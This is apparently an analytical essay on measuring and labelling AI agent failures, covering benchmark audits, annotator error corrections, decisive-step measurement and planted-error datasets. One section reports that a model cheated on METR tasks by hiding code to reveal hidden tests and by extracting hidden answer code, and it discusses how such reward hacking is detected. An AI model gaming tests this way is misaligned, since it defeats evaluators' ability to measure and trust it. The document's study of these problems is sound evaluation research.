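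A query that reproduces the stored answer is better evidence than another reading of the trace, because it shows exactly what the benchmark required. A person still had to judge whether that requirement was justified, and for most columns one engineer did this alone. Three annotators relabelled 50 of the columns from the second agent's reports and agreed at a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85 on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault, but because they all relied on those reports, a mistake in them could have misled all three.

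The engineer blamed the benchmark for 218 of the 660 mismatches:

| Fault in the benchmark | Columns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The script rejected an equivalent answer | 156 | The agent wrote a growth rate as 0.0441, and the script expected 4.41 |
| The description was ambiguous | 32 | "The 2010 season" of a sport whose seasons span two years |
| The stored answer was wrong | 30 | The "most influential user" had to have a reputation score of exactly 995, which ranked 306th |

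These counts give three very different measures of how often the benchmark was at fault. It was at fault in 33.0% of mismatched columns, contributed to the failure of 82.7% of the tasks, and was the only cause of failure in 14.8% of the tasks. The two task figures are so far apart because a task has many columns, and 55 of the 81 tasks had faults of both kinds.

Zanoli and colleagues corrected the script to accept equivalent formats and removed the 30 columns with wrong answers. They had considered repairing those answers, but when three engineers independently wrote queries for them, pairs of engineers got the same result only 57.8% of the time. They left the ambiguous descriptions unchanged because they thought agents should be able to handle ambiguity. With these changes, the same agent passed 66 tables, or 32.51%. Correcting the script alone would have raised the count to 61, and removing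 the columns alone would have raised it to 50.

A second agent design using the same model passed 41 tables under the old rules, five fewer than the first design. Under the new rules, both designs passed 66.

The audit may have attributed too few mismatches to the benchmark. To test the new script, three engineers judged 50 columns without knowing either script's results. They agreed with all 20 sampled changes. But of 15 columns that both scripts rejected, they considered 7 equivalent to the stored answer. If that proportion held for all 474 columns of this kind, more than 200 further mismatches would not be the agent's fault. Fifteen columns are too few to establish this, and the paper's account of them is inconsistent, since it also reports that neither script matched the engineers on any of the 15. Still, the 33.0% depends on attributions that engineers looking at the same values sometimes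 disagreed with.

### When the annotator makes mistakes

A model annotator misses some failures and reports others that aren't there, and the two kinds of mistake partly cancel in a rate. How far they cancel follows from two standard measures. Recall is the share of true cases that the annotator flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are true. Dividing one by the other removes the number of correct flags:

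recall / precision = (correct flags / true cases) / (correct flags / all flags) = all flags / true cases

A nearly correct failure rate doesn't show that the individual labels are correct, because missed failures and false positives partly cancel out. MAST's model annotator had a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.833 over all failure modes together. For every 100 failures that people marked, it missed 23 and wrongly added about 15, for a total of 92. Its failure rate would therefore be only 8% lower than the human one, despite about 38 mistakes. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes the same effect in a judge that made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which shifted the overall rate by only four percentage points.

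A pooled ratio of 0.92 can also hide much larger errors in individual failure modes. The next table assumes that an annotator always finds 77% of true cases and wrongly flags 2% of traces without the failure.

| True share of traces | Flagged share | Flagged / true |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32.0% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 17.0% | 0.85 |
| 8% | 8.0% | 1.00 |
| 2% | 3.5% | 1.75 |

The annotator misses and wrongly flags failures at the same rates in every row, but it understates how often common failures occur and overstates how often rare ones do. When a failure is rare, almost all traces lack it, so the annotator can wrongly flag it in many traces but miss it in only a few. As a result, the reported frequencies of different failure modes will be closer together than the true frequencies.

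Annotators find some failures more easily than others. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), models that labelled whole debates between agents sometimes identified the broad categories of failure. They did much worse on narrow categories, which required them to follow the evidence from turn to turn and decide whether a later reply had corrected an earlier mistake.

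Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found an extreme case in a conversational agent that takes food and drink orders. A model judge scored each conversation for understanding the customer's intent, for the brand's tone of voice and for personalisation, and could add a note about any suspected bug. It wrote notes for 125 of 220 conversations. By a keyword count, 114 notes described problems with confirming an order or keeping track of the basket, and one described a problem with tone. The judge had no score for orders or baskets, and it filed 121 of the 125 notes under brand voice. A count based on the scores would therefore have shown tone as nearly the agent's only fault.

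Comparisons between two systems are least reliable when the annotator makes different mistakes on each. Suppose 20% of the traces from each system contain a failure, and the annotator finds 77% of these in both. It wrongly flags 2% of the other traces from the first system and 10% from the second, perhaps because the second writes long messages that resemble the failure. The reported rates are 17.0% and 23.4%, although the systems fail equally often. The same kind of error could affect MAST's finding that MetaGPT had 1.56 times as many verification failures as ChatDev. If the annotator flagged 1.25 times the true number of failures for MetaGPT and 0.80 times the true number for ChatDev, it would produce this result even if both systems had the same number of failures. Nothing suggests that these ratios were so far apart, but nobody measured them for each system.

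*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives an exact formula for how much an annotator's errors distort a comparison of two systems' failure rates. The annotator's net error on each system is the share of traces it wrongly flags minus the share it wrongly passes. The distortion is the difference between the two net errors. High overall accuracy doesn't limit this difference much, because an accurate annotator can still flag too many traces from one system and too few from the other.

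Crayton tested this with prompts instead of agents. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, and an automatic scorer flagged answers that made unsupported claims. The scorer did well on a balanced sample of 288 answers, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.916. But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. With 48 answers per prompt, this variation could be due to chance.

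The stronger evidence comes from 300 cases in which the same model answered the same question under different prompts. Using the scorer's labels, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 percentage points more unsupported claims than a neutral one. Using the reference labels, the difference was 2.3 points and might have been zero. The scorer's estimate was 7.0 points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 12.8. The choice of annotator therefore changed the finding, but the test can't show which annotator was right because the reference labels came from another language model.

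### When a team has to decide what counts as failure

METR, which tests the capabilities of AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each model it measures. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR (2026) calculated three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same runs. The model had often cheated, and the result depended on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

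| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts runs in which a model cheats as failures. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this puts GPT-5.6 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting those runs as successes would put GPT-5.6 far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement.

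Each rule measures something different. The first counts a model that cheated as unable to do the task, though it might have managed honestly if it had tried. The last measures how often the model gets past the scoring program. Leaving the runs out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on others of similar length, and here it left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The scoring rule also affects which traces get read, because a team that labels only failed runs will see the cheating only if those runs are scored as failures.

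METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the task's hidden tests with code it had hidden in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR says the wording of tasks and harness prompts can also affect how often a model cheats.

Identifying these runs is itself a labelling task. Under the standard process in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. This review keeps false alarms out of the results, but it doesn't cover unflagged runs.

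NIST, the US standards agency, deals with that risk by deliberately setting the first stage to flag too many cases. For example, its reviewer models may flag every internet search, or every successful solution that differs from the expected one, and people then remove the false alarms.

An early test shows that a single detection method can miss cases of cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) compared a search for suspiciously high scores with a model that read the agent's outputs. On one set of runs, both methods found two cases, the model alone found two more, and the score search alone found one. If the methods miss cases independently, the usual formula for estimating an animal population from two rounds of trapping gives 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 cases, one more than the five found. This estimate rests on very few cases, and a subtle cheat might well escape both methods.

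Reviewers also have to decide what counts as cheating. In one case, an agent wrote code to read answers that it wrongly believed were stored in its environment. METR counted this as cheating but acknowledged that the label was debatable. It also found that cheating is easy to recognise when the model describes its strategy, but that reviewers may otherwise need to know the task and read the code closely.

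### Correcting for the annotator's errors

Choosing between 11.3 and 270 hours, or between checking for Collapse first and checking for Drift first, means deciding what to count, and a team can't do that with a formula. It can, however, estimate an annotator's errors from a sample of human labels and adjust the failure rate for them.

The older of two common methods comes from medical testing, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978. It uses sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and specificity, the share of traces without the failure that the annotator correctly leaves unflagged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges from the two sources of flags, which are true cases that the judge finds and other traces that it flags by mistake:

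flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a model with a sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 18% of traces as failures, the corrected failure rate is (0.18 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.77 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.16 / 0.75, or 21.3%.

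The corrected rate is sensitive to small errors in specificity. If the true specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.98, the corrected rate would be 18.1%, almost the same as the uncorrected 18%. A published interval therefore has to include the uncertainty in both sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the model labels 1,000 traces, and a team estimates sensitivity from 40 other traces with the failure and specificity from 160 without it. The uncorrected 18% has an interval of about ±2.4 percentage points, while the corrected 21.3% has one of about ±5.4. The first interval is too narrow because it is calculated as if the model's labels had no errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides an interval that includes this uncertainty and a way to divide up the human labelling to make the interval narrower.

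The formula becomes unreliable when the annotator is poor. Its denominator approaches zero as the sum of sensitivity and specificity approaches 1, where the model flags traces with and without the failure equally often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected rate then becomes unstable. The corrected rate can also be negative. If a model with a specificity of 0.98 flags only 1% of traces, fewer than its expected false alarms, the corrected rate is −1.3%. In one dataset in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

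If an annotator flags nothing, its reported failure rate can't be corrected, because its sensitivity is zero and the correction formula divides zero by zero. In the ordering system that Zhang, Wang and Lei studied, an automatic gate decided whether each conversation had failed. It ignored the judge's scores and used only crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate reported no failures, while people confirmed 23 defects.

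### Adding the average human-minus-model difference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The model labels all the traces. People label a random sample that the model has labelled too, and the team calculates how much the two rates differ on that sample. It then adds the difference to the model's overall rate:

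corrected rate = model's rate on all traces + (human rate − model's rate on the sample)

In a hypothetical example, a model flags a particular failure in 18% of 1,000 traces. People read another 200 traces, drawn at random from the same source, and find the failure in 42 (21%). The model flags 35 of these 200 (17.5%), because it misses 10 true cases and adds 3 false ones. Adding the 3.5-point difference to the model's original 18% gives a corrected rate of 21.5%.

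The human sample alone would have given 21%, with an interval of about ±5.6 points. Adding the model's labels narrows the interval to about ±4.2 points. Without the model, people would have had to read around 350 traces to get the same precision. The interval narrows because the model usually agrees with people, so the difference between their labels varies less from trace to trace than the human labels do. If the model agreed with people much less often, adding its labels would widen the interval.

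A refinement called PPI++ guards against that. In the form given in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, it starts from the human rate and adds a fraction of the difference between the model's rate on all traces and its rate on the sample. A fraction of 1 gives the ordinary method's estimate, here 21% + (18% − 17.5%) = 21.5%, and a fraction of 0 gives the human rate of 21%. PPI++ uses the fraction that minimises the estimate's variance, so labels from a poor model have little effect.

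A team can reuse Rogan-Gladen estimates for another agent only if the annotator's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both agents' traces. Prediction-powered inference doesn't make this assumption, but it needs a new human-labelled sample for each agent. In a project that compares a dozen agents, this means much more reading, which may tempt the team to assume that the annotator's error rates are the same for every agent.

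A judge's error rates measured on a small sample may not apply to the full dataset. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge which pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, then used the Rogan-Gladen formula to correct the results for the model's sensitivity and specificity. It estimated both from 164 pairs and applied them to 65,704. None of the 164 pairs compared two human reviewers, although the larger set included such pairs. The paper calls the assumption that the error rates carry over plausible but untested.

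### The human labels and the random sample

Both corrections assume the human labels are right, so they can only move the model's rate towards the rate people would have reported. If people overlook a fifth of real failures and never report false ones, the 21.5% in the example should be about 27%, and reading more traces in the same way won't reveal the error. In the computer-use audit, the two human groups reported different rates of wrong verdicts for the same runs, so the corrected rate would have depended on which group labelled the sample.

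The human labels also have to be independent of the judge model. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed the judge's verdict, which the paper lists as a weakness. If people copy some of the judge's mistakes, the measured difference between their labels and the judge's shrinks, and so does the correction.

The other assumption is that the sample was drawn at random from the traces the rate describes. Teams often prefer to have people read the difficult cases, such as those on which two models disagree. This helps them find errors but gives a poor estimate of how common errors are. On Crayton's deliberately difficult sample, the scorer's F1 score was 0.669, compared with 0.916 on the balanced sample. Beesetty's sample was balanced across the inspector's verdicts, so he presents the ratio of 1.81 as a property of that sample, not of the benchmark.

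A team can oversample some traces if it knows each trace's chance of selection and weights the labels accordingly. The Rogan-Gladen formula also works on a sample with extra true failures, because it uses separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, as long as the team chose randomly among the failures and among the non-failures. But choosing traces because the model flagged them distorts both estimates unless the team weights the labels.

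Comparing two systems takes more human labels than estimating one rate, because the errors in both corrections add up. Crayton used the Rogan-Gladen formula to correct an 11.3-point difference between two prompts, with 48 labelled answers for each. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, which is too wide to be useful. The reference annotator's labels for the 300 matched cases gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. The equivalent for two agents would be to run both on the same tasks and have people label both agents' runs on a random subset of them.

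## Do agreed labels identify the cause of a failure?

Annotators can agree on the first visible mistake and still miss the cause of a failure. Suppose an agent fixing a bug reads some code and wrongly concludes that the fault is in another part of the program. It searches there, edits a file and runs a test, which fails. The useless edit and the failed test are easy to find in the trace, so annotators may all mark the edit. But if the agent almost never recovers from such a wrong conclusion, it lost nearly all its chance of success several steps before the edit. A statistical correction based on the annotators' labels would preserve their answer.

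If someone rewinds the run to just before the edit, the agent is still working from the wrong explanation. A verifier trained on labels that mark the edit learns to detect a failure only once it has become unavoidable.

### Measuring when an agent loses its chance

Shen and colleagues looked for the point of loss without asking anyone to read the trace. They returned a coding agent to many points in a failed run, let it continue from each one repeatedly, and counted how often it succeeded. They call the probability of success from a given point its prefix value:

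V(t) = probability that the agent succeeds, given everything it has done and seen up to step t and the number of steps it has left

The drop at a step is the value before it minus the value after it:

drop at step t = V(t − 1) − V(t)

In the invented run below, the agent starts with a 60% chance of fixing the bug.

| Step | What the agent does | Value after the step | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the bug report | 0.60 | 0.00 |
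| 2 | Opens the faulty file | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Decides that the fault is elsewhere and searches there | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 4 | Edits the wrong file | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | Runs a test, which fails, and gives up | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The drops add up to the starting value of 0.60 because a failed run ends at zero. Step 3 accounts for three quarters of the loss. An annotator looking for the earliest clear error might well choose step 4, which accounts for a twelfth.

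Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest drop the decisive step. They classify the failure as a cliff if that step accounts for at least half of the total loss, and as erosion otherwise. The point of no return is the earliest step from which the chance of success is below 15%, with 95% confidence, at every later point they measured.

The agent was Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, in a simple harness. It had up to 100 steps for each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with tests that check the repair. The team ran every task eight times. The agent succeeded all eight times on 77 tasks and never on 28. The team took failed runs only from the 21 tasks the agent solved between two and six times, because when an agent almost never solves a task, its chance of success can't fall much further.

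To return the agent to step 20, for example, a program started a fresh copy of the software environment, repeated the first 20 recorded commands and checked that the results matched the record. It then gave the agent the same messages and let it continue. The team began with eight continuations at regular intervals and added more where the success rate changed. Measuring 47 failed runs took 15,576 continuations, or about 331 per run.

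In one of those runs, the agent was fixing a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. By the end of step 5 it had read the relevant code, and 9 of 32 continuations from that point succeeded. At step 6, having decided that a different part of the library must handle the spacing, it ran a harmless file search, and none of the 32 continuations from there succeeded. Three model judges put the first mistake at step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full. A fourth chose step 49, a test run that passed.

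### Where the labels fell

The four judges were OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3. Each read the 47 failed traces and 10 successful ones. They were instructed to identify the earliest thought or action that was wrong given the evidence available at the time and that contributed to the failure, or to answer that there was no mistake.

GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-5.5 and o3, which Shen and colleagues treat as three separate lineages, gave the same answer on only 3 of the 57 traces. According to the published labels, only one of those three traces was a failed run, and all three models answered "no mistake" for it. The agent's estimated chance of success in that run fell by about 65 percentage points at step 19. When the team later had the agent start the task over with only as many steps as it had left at that point, it succeeded in seven of eight attempts.

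The two GPT-6 judges, which matched on 52 of the 57 traces, both reported a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs.

A person with a software engineering background labelled 30 of the failed runs and the ten successful ones under the same definition of an error, without seeing the outcomes or anyone else's labels. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the same 40 traces from the same pages. Both were much more cautious than the GPT-6 judges. The person reported a mistake in one successful run, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported none. The table shows where all the answers on failed runs fell. The largest drop is usually a single step, but in 13 runs the team could only narrow it to a short stretch.

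| Position of the label | Four judges, 188 answers | Person, 30 answers | Claude Opus 5.5, 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the largest drop | 67 | 3 | 3 |
| At the largest drop | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 | 8 | 8 |
| After the point of no return | 43 | 10 | 7 |
| "No mistake" | 26 | 7 | 11 |

The person did slightly better than the judges, placing 2 of 23 labels at the largest drop compared with the judges' 7 of 162, but these counts are too small to establish a difference.

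If agreement were a sign that annotators had found the cause, the labels that two of them share should be at the largest drop more often. Comparing the published labels run by run gives little support for that:

| Two annotators | Failed runs both read | Runs on which they named the same step | Of these, at the largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 43 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 and o3 | 47 | 8 | 0 |
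| Person and Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 | 9 | 1 |

The last row is the closest to a consensus label from a person and a model working blind. Seven of their nine shared labels came after the largest drop, and three of those seven came after the point of no return. The two also agreed that six other runs contained no mistake, although all six had failed.

In a more direct test, which doesn't depend on finding the largest drop, the team ran at least 16 continuations immediately before and after each step that a judge had labelled. Of the 95 distinct steps, 64 showed no drop, 27 showed a drop of less than 20 points, and only four showed a larger one. Counting each judge's label separately, 66% of the labels were at a step with no measured drop. Only 10 of the person's 23 labels had measurements on both sides, and five of those showed no drop.

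Judges tended to mark the point where the agent stated a wrong idea or acted on it. Edits made up 31% of their labels but 6% of the decisive steps, where the agent was mostly reading. In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came at or before the agent's first edit. Most labels did not mark the first visible symptom either. In the runs with an explicit failure signal, such as a failing test after the first edit, only 3 of 138 labels were within one step of that signal.

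The labels are still better than guesses. On average, 16% of a run's total loss occurred within one step of a GPT-6 judge's label and 14% within one step of the person's, compared with 4% for a step chosen at random. But agreement with other judges is a poor guide to which annotator does best. GPT-6 Luna, a small model included for contrast, agreed most often with judges from other lineages but came fourth when the team ranked models and simple rules by the share of the loss near their labels.

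### How far to trust the measured drops

The figure of 7 in 188 makes the judges look worse than they were, because the decisive step is uncertain. Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the fitted curves and found that it recovered the step with the largest drop in only 28% of repetitions and came within three steps of it in 47%. A perfect judge would therefore have missed the published decisive step in many runs. In four of the 47 runs, the decisive step comes after the point of no return, when the agent's chances were already very low.

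With 16 continuations on each side of a labelled step, the test can also easily miss small losses. If the true chance of success fell from 50% to 40% at that step, the test would show no drop about 35% of the time, compared with about 5% for a fall from 50% to 20%. The test is therefore good evidence that most labels did not mark a large loss, but weak evidence that they marked no loss at all. In six runs, the agent's estimated chance of success was 12% or less before its first step, so no label in those runs could have marked a large drop.

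Thirty of the 47 failures were erosion, in which the agent lost its chance of success over many steps. These failures may not have a single cause. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* similarly allows several labels per trace because several causes can interact in one failure.

A deeper difficulty is that the prefix value compares each step with what this agent usually does. Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake at step 10 in 80% of its attempts, always fails after making it, and succeeds in 90% of its other attempts. Its chance of success before step 10 is 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%, so the mistake lowers it by only 18 points, although correcting the mistake would raise it from zero to 90%. If the agent always made the mistake, there would be no drop at all. Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error in Who&When in terms of correction, so a label could be right under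 their definition even where the prefix value barely changes. The study shows that most labels miss the points where this agent's chance of success changed, but it did not test what correcting the labelled steps would have done.

The number of steps available also matters. A continuation from step 60 had only 40 steps left, and 31% of all continuations ran out of steps. The team repeated part of the measurement on ten runs, giving each continuation the full 100 steps. The decisive step stayed within three steps of its earlier position in six runs and moved later in the other four. Some late drops therefore reflect a shortage of steps more than a bad decision.

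The failures came from only 21 of the 150 tasks (14%), and the results may not hold for tasks that the agent nearly always or never solves. The program could faithfully replay only 70 of the 94 traces it tried, because the others printed values that change on each run, such as random tokens. One person labelled the traces, so nobody knows whether a second person would have chosen the same steps.

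A second agent, based on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, gave similar results for the labels. In 60 failed runs, the judges picked the decisive step in 14 of their 240 answers, and 63% of the labels showed no drop. The two GPT-6 judges reported a mistake in all ten successful runs. The Qwen agent ran out of steps in 58% of its continuations, so Shen and colleagues use it only to confirm their findings about the labels.

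### Starting over at a label

A step label that doesn't identify the cause of a failure can still be useful if a program can use it to decide when to abandon a run and start the task again. For each failed run, Shen and colleagues calculated a restart point, the first step at which starting over with the remaining steps gives a chance of success at least 10 points higher than continuing. They then estimated the results of starting over at that point, at the step a judge labelled, or at a fixed step.

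| When the agent starts over | Success on all runs | Success on failed runs only |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 44% | 0% |
| Measured restart point | 57% | 29% |
| Decisive step | 56% | 26% |
| Point of no return | 53% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 40% | 32% |
| GPT-6 Astra's label | 37% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5's label | 36% | 16% |
| o3's label | 41% | 12% |
| Step 10, always | 37% | 37% |

Restarting at the measured point raises success by 13 points, while restarting at the point a judge labelled lowers it by 3 to 8. But the comparison is biased towards the measured points. The team had measured only failed runs, so it assumed that a program using the measurements would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed. A program using a judge's labels would interrupt successful runs as often as that judge had flagged mistakes in the ten successful traces.

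The last column removes that difference by including only failed runs. On these, restarting at either GPT-6 judge's label does slightly better than restarting at the measured point, and always restarting at step 10 does better still. The judges' labels come early, at step 19 on average, which leaves plenty of steps for another attempt. The losses in the middle column therefore come largely from false alarms on successful runs. A developer who knows that a run has failed could restart at a GPT-6 judge's label and do about as well as by using hundreds of continuations to find the restart point.

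The team also tested the measured restart points with new runs. Thirty of the failed runs had such a point, and the agent made eight fresh attempts from each. It succeeded in 39% of the 240 attempts, compared with an estimated 26% if it had carried on. In 13 of the 30 runs, however, the restart point was step 0, where starting over is the same as carrying on. Calculations from the published counts give a success rate of 26% in those 13 runs, against an estimated 27% for carrying on. In the other 17, the rate was 49% against an estimated 25%. Restarting therefore helped more than the average suggests, but in fewer runs. The team made no fresh attempts from the steps the judges labelled, so only estimates exist for those.

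### Errors planted on purpose

Hundreds of continuations per run are too many for most datasets. Creating a fault deliberately takes less computation and also gives a known faulty step. Who&When Pro, for example, makes an agent go wrong at one step by adding an instruction to its prompt, then lets the run continue. The dataset records that step as the right answer, so no annotator has to judge where the error is.

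A known location is useful for testing judges only if they have to understand the run to find it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) proposes four tests of whether judges need that understanding.

The first check, input restriction, tests whether part of a trace is enough to predict the label. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-frequency classifier that scores each step on its own and picks the step with the highest score. It found the planted error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, a system that does household tasks in a text-based simulation, and in 95.2% of the 3,276 runs of another system, smolagents. Given the whole trace, GPT-4.1 found the error in 58.8% of the ALFAgent runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2%.

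In one ALFAgent run, the agent notes at step 7 that a book is not in the drawer it has just opened. At step 8 it writes that it has accounted for the book and heads for the sofa to put it down. A reader has to compare the two steps to see that the claim is false. Instead of comparing steps, the classifier relies on words such as "already", "so" and "now", which are more common where an error was injected. Removing the most obvious recurring phrases, such as "repetitive loop", lowered its accuracy only to 98.4%. Xu and Gao could not tell whether the wording reveals that an error was injected or states the mistake clearly enough to be recognised.

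ALFAgent has an even simpler cue. The dataset contains no written reasoning from the agent after the injection, so a rule that picks the last step with any reasoning identifies the faulty step in 310 of the 311 runs (99.7%), regardless of what the text says.

The second test, cue following, checks whether a judge relies on such a cue. Xu and Gao had another model fill the empty fields with plausible remarks about the task, which moved the end of the reasoning to the last step but left the planted error where it was. GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 points of accuracy and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0, but the two models changed none of their 361 correct answers to the last step.

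Judges trained on the dataset's labels scored much lower when the remarks were added. Xu and Gao trained two small open-weight models twice each, and all four versions scored between 99.7% and 100% on the original traces. With the remarks added, the two versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 97.7 and 99.0 points, and the two versions of the 8-billion-parameter model lost 35.7 and 30.9. Before training, the larger model had lost only 4.5 points on the same text, so the remarks were not very confusing on their own.

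The training had rewarded these models for noticing where the reasoning stopped, because that was enough to get almost every label right. Once the reasoning continued to the end, its stopping point no longer marked the error, and the models had not learned a dependable way to check the agent's claims against earlier steps. At most 8.4% of their answers moved to the new end of the reasoning, and the others that became wrong landed at various steps after the error. Counting only the answers that moved to the new end would therefore have made the trained judges look sound, but their fall in accuracy shows how much they depended on the stopping point.

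The third test, residual accuracy, scores a judge only on traces where a cue-based predictor fails. The test has almost nothing to score on ALFAgent, because the classifier is never wrong there. It is more informative on AFTraj, whose test set has 108 planted errors and 55 natural failures. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads one turn at a time each found the first faulty turn in 82 of the 163 failures. Their abilities differ despite the equal totals, since both succeeded on only 36 of the same failures, and GPT-4.1 was right on 46 of the 81 that the classifier missed.

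The last test, aggregation, checks whether a ranking stays the same with a different mix of failures or a different scoring rule. The classifier was right on 65.7% of AFTraj's planted errors and 20.0% of natural failures, while GPT-4.1 was right on 48.1% and 54.5%, respectively. The two tie overall because planted errors make up 66.3% of the test set. With fewer of them, GPT-4.1 would lead. The type of task may explain part of the classifier's 45.7-point drop from planted errors to natural failures, since all of the coding failures were planted and most of the natural failures came from other kinds of work. When Xu and Gao looked only at general agent tasks, the drop shrank to 12.5 points and could have been chance.

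The scoring rule made a similar difference on Aegis, a dataset for identifying which agents in a conversation were at fault. Blaming every agent scored 49.2% on an F1 measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. But this strategy named exactly the right agents only 1.5% of the time, compared with 20.7% for GPT-4.1.

The planted labels still correctly record where someone inserted an error. But a judge can reproduce them without being able to diagnose a failure, and a judge trained on them may fail on traces from real use, where the cue is missing. An agent could also recover from a planted error and then fail for another reason. Measuring the prefix value before and after the planted step would show whether the agent lost its chance of success there.

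### Repairs that don't need the exact cause

Developers often want to know what to change in a system, and a label can help with that even if it doesn't mark the exact step that caused the failure. If an agent repeatedly makes edits based on wrong diagnoses, labels that mark the edit instead of the diagnosis can still lead a developer to add a check before editing. A type of failure that is labelled in many runs may also be worth fixing even if annotators have misjudged some of those runs.

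The best-known example comes from MAST, the codebook that Cemri and colleagues built from human readings of traces. A change based on MAST raised the success of ChatDev, the simulated software company, by 9.4%. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than any kappa because it comes from running the changed system rather than rereading old traces. It supports the claim that developers can use judged labels to find a part of the system worth improving.

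If a system improves after a change based on agreed labels, the improvement doesn't establish that the labels were right about individual runs. Better instructions or an extra check could help even if the fault that prompted them was rare or was a symptom of something else. The improvement alone also doesn't show that the labels were needed, because an experienced developer might have chosen the same change, or a better one, after reading a few traces. A fair test would compare the change with one chosen without the labels, at a similar cost.

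The number of tasks also affects how much weight a gain of this size deserves. If a system solved 33 of 100 tasks before a change and 42 of another 100 afterwards, the nine-point difference would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±13 points.

A team can learn more from a repair by having annotators label new traces afterwards, without knowing which version of the system produced them. If the original labels identified a real cause, the failure mode that the repair targets should become rarer, and more runs should succeed as a result. If more runs succeed but that failure mode is as common as before, the repair probably worked for some other reason. If the failure mode disappears but the success rate stays the same, the failure mode was probably a symptom.

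Testing a repair to a single run also requires a comparison. Suppose a judge names a step, someone corrects it, and the agent then succeeds. The correction may have caused the success, but agents' results also vary from one attempt to the next. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, 39% of the new attempts at previously failed runs succeeded without any advice. To find out whether a label identified something worth correcting, a team has to resume the run from the same step many times, with and without the correction, and compare the success rates.

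## Should disagreement be resolved or kept?

Rerunning an agent many times from every disputed step costs too much for most datasets, so when annotators name different steps, a team has to decide whether to make them settle on one label or publish all of their answers. The better choice depends on why they disagreed. Settling on one label can correct a mistake if an annotator overlooked a tool's output, but it discards a good diagnosis if correcting either step would have saved the run.

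### The case for settling on one label

One view is that most disagreement between annotators is error, and that discussion is an easy way to remove it. In a long trace, an annotator can easily miss the one message that explains the failure, and may change the label as soon as a colleague points to it. And when two annotators disagree about whether correcting step 4 would have saved the run, one of them is wrong, even if both are experienced.

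Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, followed this principle to produce unanimous labels for TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed traces from three agent systems. Their three annotators each had at least a year's experience building and debugging such systems. In the first round, they independently named the responsible agent and the decisive step, and noted whether they were sure. They then met to review every trace that any of them was unsure about, and discussed each one until all three agreed, without voting. In the last round, each annotator checked some of the others' labels, and the team reopened any that looked inconsistent.

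In the first round, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The annotators agreed fairly well before they discussed anything, so slips and unclear rules plausibly caused many of the remaining differences. Chen and colleagues write that they divided the traces evenly among the annotators but do not say how many all three labelled, which makes it hard to judge how much evidence supports the two alphas.

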